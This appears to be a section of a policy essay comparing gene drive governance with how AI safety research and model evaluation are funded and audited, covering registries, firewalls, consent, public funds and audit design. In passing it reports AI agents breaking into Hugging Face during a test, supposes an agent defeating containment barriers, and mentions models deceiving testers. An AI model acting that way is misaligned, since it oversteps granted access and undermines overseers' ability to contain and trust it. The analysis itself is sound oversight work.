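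Funders and researchers had been discussing a registry since 2018. In February 2024 *Taking stock* described those discussions but reported no working registry. It still called the field's record on transparency "commendable". Stephanie James of FNIH and Isabelle Coche of Emerging Ag, who had recruited scientists for the CBD's forum in 2017, helped write the paper, so they were partly assessing their own work.

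The CBD's rules on conflicts of interest have achieved more, though late. *Driving Harm, Reversing Precaution?* (Sirinathsinghji, 2026) adds details of what appears to be the same case of an undeclared interest in the CBD's risk assessment group. The member, who had ties to a leading gene drive project, led the first draft of the section on mosquitoes and was the only member to present to the group on the assessment method it later adopted. After the complaint, an expert from a member government became co-lead and rewrote much of the mosquito section, adding risks and uncertainties, but the group kept the method.

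Sirinathsinghji wrote for Third World Network, which has campaigned for a moratorium, so her account is not neutral. But it fits what the CBD's staff reported, and it illustrates a general problem with late disclosure. Disclosure after the work has begun may change a document's wording, but by then the experts are already arguing about a draft written by someone with an interest in the outcome.

AI safety has no common registry of this kind either, but its main donor, Coefficient Giving, discloses more than the core commitments require. It publishes many of its grants in public databases, with exceptions where publication could create safety risks, such as for grantees in politically sensitive places. Target Malaria's experience in Burkina Faso suggests that this exception is sensible, but outsiders can't tell how much money it covers.

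A grants database also doesn't show what donors own. In its conflict of interest policy, Coefficient Giving openly acknowledges that many of its staff have close ties to organisations that benefit from its grants. It defines a conflict as one between an individual's private interests and their work for the grantmaker. Shares in an AI company that donors hold for charity may not count under that definition because no individual would profit from them, even though the shares' value affects how much the grantmaker can spend.

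A useful AI registry would therefore need to cover shareholdings as well as grants, and to name the original donor when money passes through an intermediary, as much of Horizon's funding does. Even then, readers could learn from it whom to be wary of, but not whether anything had gone wrong.

### A firewall between funder and findings

A firewall is a rule that keeps a funder from choosing, steering or editing the work it pays for. The best example in gene drives is the National Academies' 2016 report, which was funded by four gene drive funders and some of the Academies' own money.

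Under the academies' usual procedure, sponsors help set the questions, but the academies choose the committee and outside experts review its report. *Anomaly handling and the politics of gene drives* (Evans and Palmer, 2017) describes the committee's first meeting, in July 2015, where the four funders explained why they wanted the study. The NIH spoke of supporting the best science to improve health, and the Gates Foundation of persistent problems such as malaria. DARPA's speaker warned that scientific communities might not have time to deliberate, even though his agency was helping to fund the committee's deliberations.

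Committee members immediately objected to the funders' framing because the wording of their task presumed that some development of gene drives was inevitable. According to Evans and Palmer, the final report put precaution ahead of the continued innovation that the funders had prioritized. The National Academies headlined their 2016 press release *Gene-Drive Modified Organisms Are Not Ready to Be Released Into Environment*, which a sponsor eager for release would have been unlikely to choose.

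The firewall therefore protected the committee's findings from the funders' influence, but not fully the questions it was asked. The funders had drawn up the statement of task. According to the National Academies' project page, the committee was to identify gaps that regulators might need to fill but not to "develop specific proposals for new regulations". The committee found that existing ways of assessing field experiments were inadequate for gene drives, and that regulating gene drives did not fit within the remit of any of the three main American agencies, but it could not draft specific rules to address these problems. The restriction may have been meant only to keep scientists out of the legislature's business, but it left the most important practical question, how to regulate gene drives, to others.

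A firewall also covers only one study, while experts' careers last decades. Both co-chairs of the committee, James Collins and Elizabeth Heitman, later co-wrote the core commitments, which DARPA supported. They were obvious people to ask, so this is not evidence of a reward. But it shows how hard it is to find experts in a small field who will never deal with the funder again.

The nearest AI equivalents are the funding policies that evaluators write for themselves, such as METR's refusal of company money. These policies control where money comes from, but they don't control what a funder can do after paying, as the academies' procedure does. An evaluator could refuse all company money and still let a donor read the draft or suggest which model to test first.

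AI evaluators also need a firewall between themselves and the companies they study. The academies' committee could rely largely on published research and public meetings, but an evaluator needs the company's permission to see an unreleased model. Such a firewall would remove powers like OpenAI's right to redact METR and Redwood's report.

Copying the academies would help with the first problem. A donor could pay a university or an academy to appoint a panel on, say, chip export controls, but not choose its members or see the draft. The panel should also write its own questions, since who wrote them was the weak point in 2016. The panel would still exist only if the donor wanted a study of chip controls.

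### Permission before release

Decision 14/19 of the CBD, from 2018, sets conditions that governments should meet before they consider releasing a gene drive organism, even for an experiment. They should carry out a scientific risk assessment of each case and have measures in place to limit harm. They should also seek or obtain the consent of indigenous peoples and local communities that the release might affect.

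The third condition leaves governments considerable discretion. Thizy, Coche and de Vries (2020), in *Providing a policy framework for responsible gene drive research*, note that it applies only "where appropriate" and in line with national circumstances and legislation. Because the condition is that governments seek or obtain consent, a government could apparently ask a village, be refused and still go ahead.

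National law is the main safeguard for gene drives. According to *Considerations for first field trials of low-threshold gene drive*, developers will have to apply to national regulators in Africa, mostly under laws based on international agreements such as the Cartagena Protocol. Developers would first discuss their plans with affected communities and funders, so a donor may help shape a trial before the regulator sees the application.

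The protocol allows a country to act to avoid harm from a modified organism proposed for import even if the science is uncertain, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Draft additional voluntary guidance materials to support the case-by-case risk assessment* (2024). But the same draft contained a sentence stating that uncertainty should not delay a gene drive organism with a demonstrated benefit to biodiversity. So experts who agree on the principle of precaution can still disagree about whether it favours waiting.

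Individuals have much less power. *Informed consent and community engagement in open field research* quotes WHO guidance that "simply living in the vicinity" of a mosquito release does not give anyone an individual right of consent. The community has to decide together, but Thizy and colleagues found no official standard for judging whether it had agreed. Research teams had begun to write their own standards. Thizy and colleagues warned that these might be biased and wanted the African Union, national governments or the WHO to set the standard instead. Their warning is more credible because Thizy worked at Imperial College London and Coche at Emerging Ag.

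Nobody has yet tested these safeguards on a real gene drive. Burkina Faso tested them on modified mosquitoes without a drive, and its government showed that it had the power to refuse when it stopped the work. The villages that hosted the releases had no evident part in that decision.

AI has no counterpart to these safeguards. A town can refuse planning permission for a data centre, but its residents will still be affected by models that companies train elsewhere. A person who declines to use a chatbot can still be the victim of a cyberattack planned with one. The closest equivalent would be a law requiring a licence before a model is released. The United States Congress has not passed such a law, and if it did, people in most other countries would still have no say.

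Requiring permission for release would also miss harm that occurs before release. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, when no one was asking for permission to put them on the market. Gene drive researchers faced a similar problem early on, because one escaped insect might start a drive spreading. In 2015 a group of them proposed that laboratories use at least two strict forms of confinement, such as a sealed room and a strain of insect that could not survive outside.

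This older safeguard may transfer better than village consent. If each of two barriers fails once in 100 tests, and the failures are independent, both will fail in the same test only once in 10,000. But a capable AI agent, unlike a mosquito, might study the barriers and defeat both with the same trick, in which case the second adds almost nothing. An AI laboratory would need barriers that work in different ways, and preferably someone outside the company to confirm that they do.

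### Public money and more donors

Public money has paid for some of the rule-making on gene drives. The risk assessment guidance that members of the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD) welcomed in 2024 began as an outline by the International Centre for Genetic Engineering and Biotechnology. Finland and the European Union paid for it, according to the CBD. Neither the Gates Foundation nor a developer had to be involved.

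Even so, the expert with undeclared ties to a gene drive project led the first draft of the mosquito section. Public funding does not guarantee independent experts, and public funders are not always neutral, as DARPA's impatience in 2015 showed.

Having several funders is more useful when it allows results to be checked. In the dispute over malaria treatment for infants, German funding enabled another group to run a trial.

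AI safety already has some public funding. In July 2025 the British government's AI Security Institute announced the Alignment Project, a research fund initially worth £15 million (about $20 million). A British programme announced in 2024 offered £8.5 million for research on making society more resilient to AI. These are useful sums for university researchers, but the Alignment Project's initial budget was little more than half of what Coefficient Giving gave Redwood in November 2025. The project's partners at launch included Anthropic and Amazon's cloud computing business, so it was not a purely public alternative to industry money.

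A bigger public fund would be the most direct way to reduce dependence on one donor. It would need to be open to groups that criticise companies and governments, and independent reviewers would need to choose the projects. If the fund supported only technical research, critics of AI policy would still have few places to apply for funding.

Private donors can also share decisions about their money. In regranting, a donor gives several people a budget each and lets them choose the recipients. The Survival and Flourishing Fund similarly asks several recommenders to assess applications, although most of its money comes from Jaan Tallinn. Having several decision-makers helps an applicant whom one of them dislikes for no good reason, but it doesn't protect grantees if the donor loses their fortune or stops giving.

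Multi-donor funds have the opposite weakness, since one team may choose all the grants. A fund with several donors and several independent decision-makers would avoid both problems, but donors might doubt the value of contributing if they could neither choose the grants nor identify one person responsible for them.

### Audits that the law requires

Regulators of modified organisms usually assess evidence that the developer supplies, so the choice of tests matters as much as the honesty of the results. That choice was behind the argument over the CBD's guidance. Under the method the guidance adopted, assessors first decide what to protect, such as a particular butterfly. They then describe each plausible chain of events by which the modified mosquito could harm it, and test hypotheses based on that chain.

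The Convention on Biological Diversity's draft called this approach widely accepted best practice. Sirinathsinghji objects that it finds only harms that somebody has thought of, and that developers have been publishing their own lists of pathways for assessors to use. She quotes a 2006 paper from the agricultural industry that described the aim as finding the "minimum quantity of data needed" to show that a modified crop was safe. She would rather have assessors look for any unexpected change in the organism.

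No one can test for everything, and an assessment without hypotheses might never end. But if the developer chooses the hypotheses, the assessment will tend to miss whatever the developer overlooked. Similarly, an AI auditor working from a list of known dangers might check whether a model helps people make weapons but never notice that it deceives its testers.

Illinois's SB 315 would require developers of advanced AI models to get outside audits. California's AB 1405, introduced in 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and would give the public a way to report auditor misconduct.

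A registry would help keep out fraudulent auditors, but it would not give auditors access to companies. Legally requiring companies to accept audits would do more to secure access. Neither measure guarantees that auditors will be independent, which depends largely on who chooses and pays them.

| Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Whom the auditor has reason to please |
|---|---|---|
| The company | The company | The company, which can hire someone else next year |
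| The company, from a public register | The company | The company, though the state can remove a bad auditor |
| A regulator | The company, through a compulsory fee | The regulator |
| A regulator | The taxpayer | The regulator and whoever sets its budget |
| The evaluator itself | A donor | The donor, and the company if access is voluntary |

The right to choose can matter more than the fee. Suppose five qualified auditors could examine a model with a borderline problem, and each has a 60% chance of reporting it. If a regulator picks one at random, the problem has a 40% chance of escaping notice. If the company can guess each auditor's attitude and picks the most lenient, the problem escapes unless all five would have reported it. The chance of that escape is

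1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 92%.

All five auditors in this example are honest and competent, and all five might be on the state's register. A regulator that assigns auditors and charges companies a fee would remove most of this advantage and leave donors with no part in legally required audits. Donors would still matter for investigating anything the law left out.

### A shareholder pays for an evaluation

The safeguards work differently in combination, as a hypothetical case shows. A charitable fund owns $2 billion of shares in an AI company and gives $10 million a year to an evaluator that tests the company's models, which is half the evaluator's budget. The evaluator finds a flaw in the latest model, and nobody at the fund has asked it to keep quiet. If publishing the flaw cut the share price by 5%, the fund would lose $100 million, ten times its annual grant.

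Disclosure would let readers know about the shares, which is most clearly useful when the evaluator reports that a model is safe. Suppose 30 of every 100 models have a serious flaw, and the evaluator never reports a flaw that isn't there. An evaluator that isn't worried about its donor would find and report 27 of the 30, so 3 of the 73 models with a clean report would be flawed, or 4%. An evaluator that is worried might report only 18, so 12 of the 82 models with a clean report would be flawed, or 15%. A reader who knows about the shares would know that the risk could be anywhere from 4% to 15%, but couldn't tell where in that range it falls.

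Suppose the fund pays an evaluator for five years in advance, with no right to see drafts or take the money back. This firewall would protect the evaluator much more in the first year than in the fifth, when it will have to ask for more money. The fund also chose this evaluator over its rivals, perhaps because it had never caused trouble.

A law requiring permission before release would give the evaluator's report more weight, which would benefit the public but worsen the evaluator's conflict of interest. An unfavorable report might then delay the product and cut the share price by 20%, costing the fund $400 million. The regulator would therefore have reason to ask for a second opinion from an evaluator with a different donor.

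More donors might not help. Suppose the fund cuts its grant to $2 million and nine other donors give $2 million each, so that each supplies a tenth of the budget. If six of the nine, like the fund, hold shares in the company, its shareholders now supply $14 million of the $20 million, compared with $10 million before. This arrangement would satisfy a rule that limited each donor's share of the budget. The rule should instead limit the total from donors with a stake in the company.

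A compulsory audit limits a philanthropic fund's influence more than the other safeguards do. If a regulator assigns the evaluator, sets the questions and pays for the work with a fee charged to the company, the fund cannot affect the audit by withdrawing its grant. But the evaluator may still depend on the fund for the rest of its budget, including research into dangers the regulator has not yet listed.

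With all five safeguards in place, the fund would have little influence over any one finding. But it would still have influenced which evaluators grew large enough for the regulator to hire, and which dangers they know how to look for.

### What the safeguards would cost

The most obvious drawback of these safeguards is delay. If a gene drive mosquito works against malaria, people die while they wait for it. Overlapping rules make delay more likely because researchers have to meet different requirements at once. Thizy and colleagues point out that the Convention on Biological Diversity's concern with environmental risk favours small, confined trials, while the WHO wants trials large enough to show an effect on disease.

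The harm from delaying an AI model is harder to estimate because it depends on what people would do with the model. A model that finds security flaws in software could help both defenders and attackers, so a three-month wait might prevent some attacks and allow others. A company in a country without the rule would not have to wait.

Funding rules would hurt small organisations most. If declaring every donor and interest cost $20,000 a year in staff time, it would take 0.1% of a $20 million budget but 20% of a $100,000 one. A limit on the share of income that can come from one donor could be even harsher. Suppose a new group gets $300,000 from its main donor and $100,000 from everyone else. If no donor may supply more than half of its income, it can accept only $100,000 from the main donor, and its budget falls from $400,000 to $200,000. The group would become more independent but lose half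 its staff. Exempting groups in their first few years would avoid much of this harm, but it would leave them dependent when a donor can most easily shape them.

Naming donors can also put grantees at risk. A group working on AI in a country with a hostile government might have good reason not to publish its donor's name. It could give the name to a regulator in confidence, but people who distrust the donor would then have to trust the regulator.

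Public funding exposes AI safety groups to political interference. A government that dislikes effective altruism could use a national AI safety fund to deny money to groups with any connection to the movement, and a government close to the AI companies could deny it to the companies' critics. Fixed terms for board members and a budget set several years in advance would make interference harder, but they would also make the fund less accountable to voters, and that accountability was one of the main reasons for preferring public money. Independent groups would still need private donors, because any that relied entirely on the fund could lose their funding and close, as Congress's Office of Technology Assessment did.
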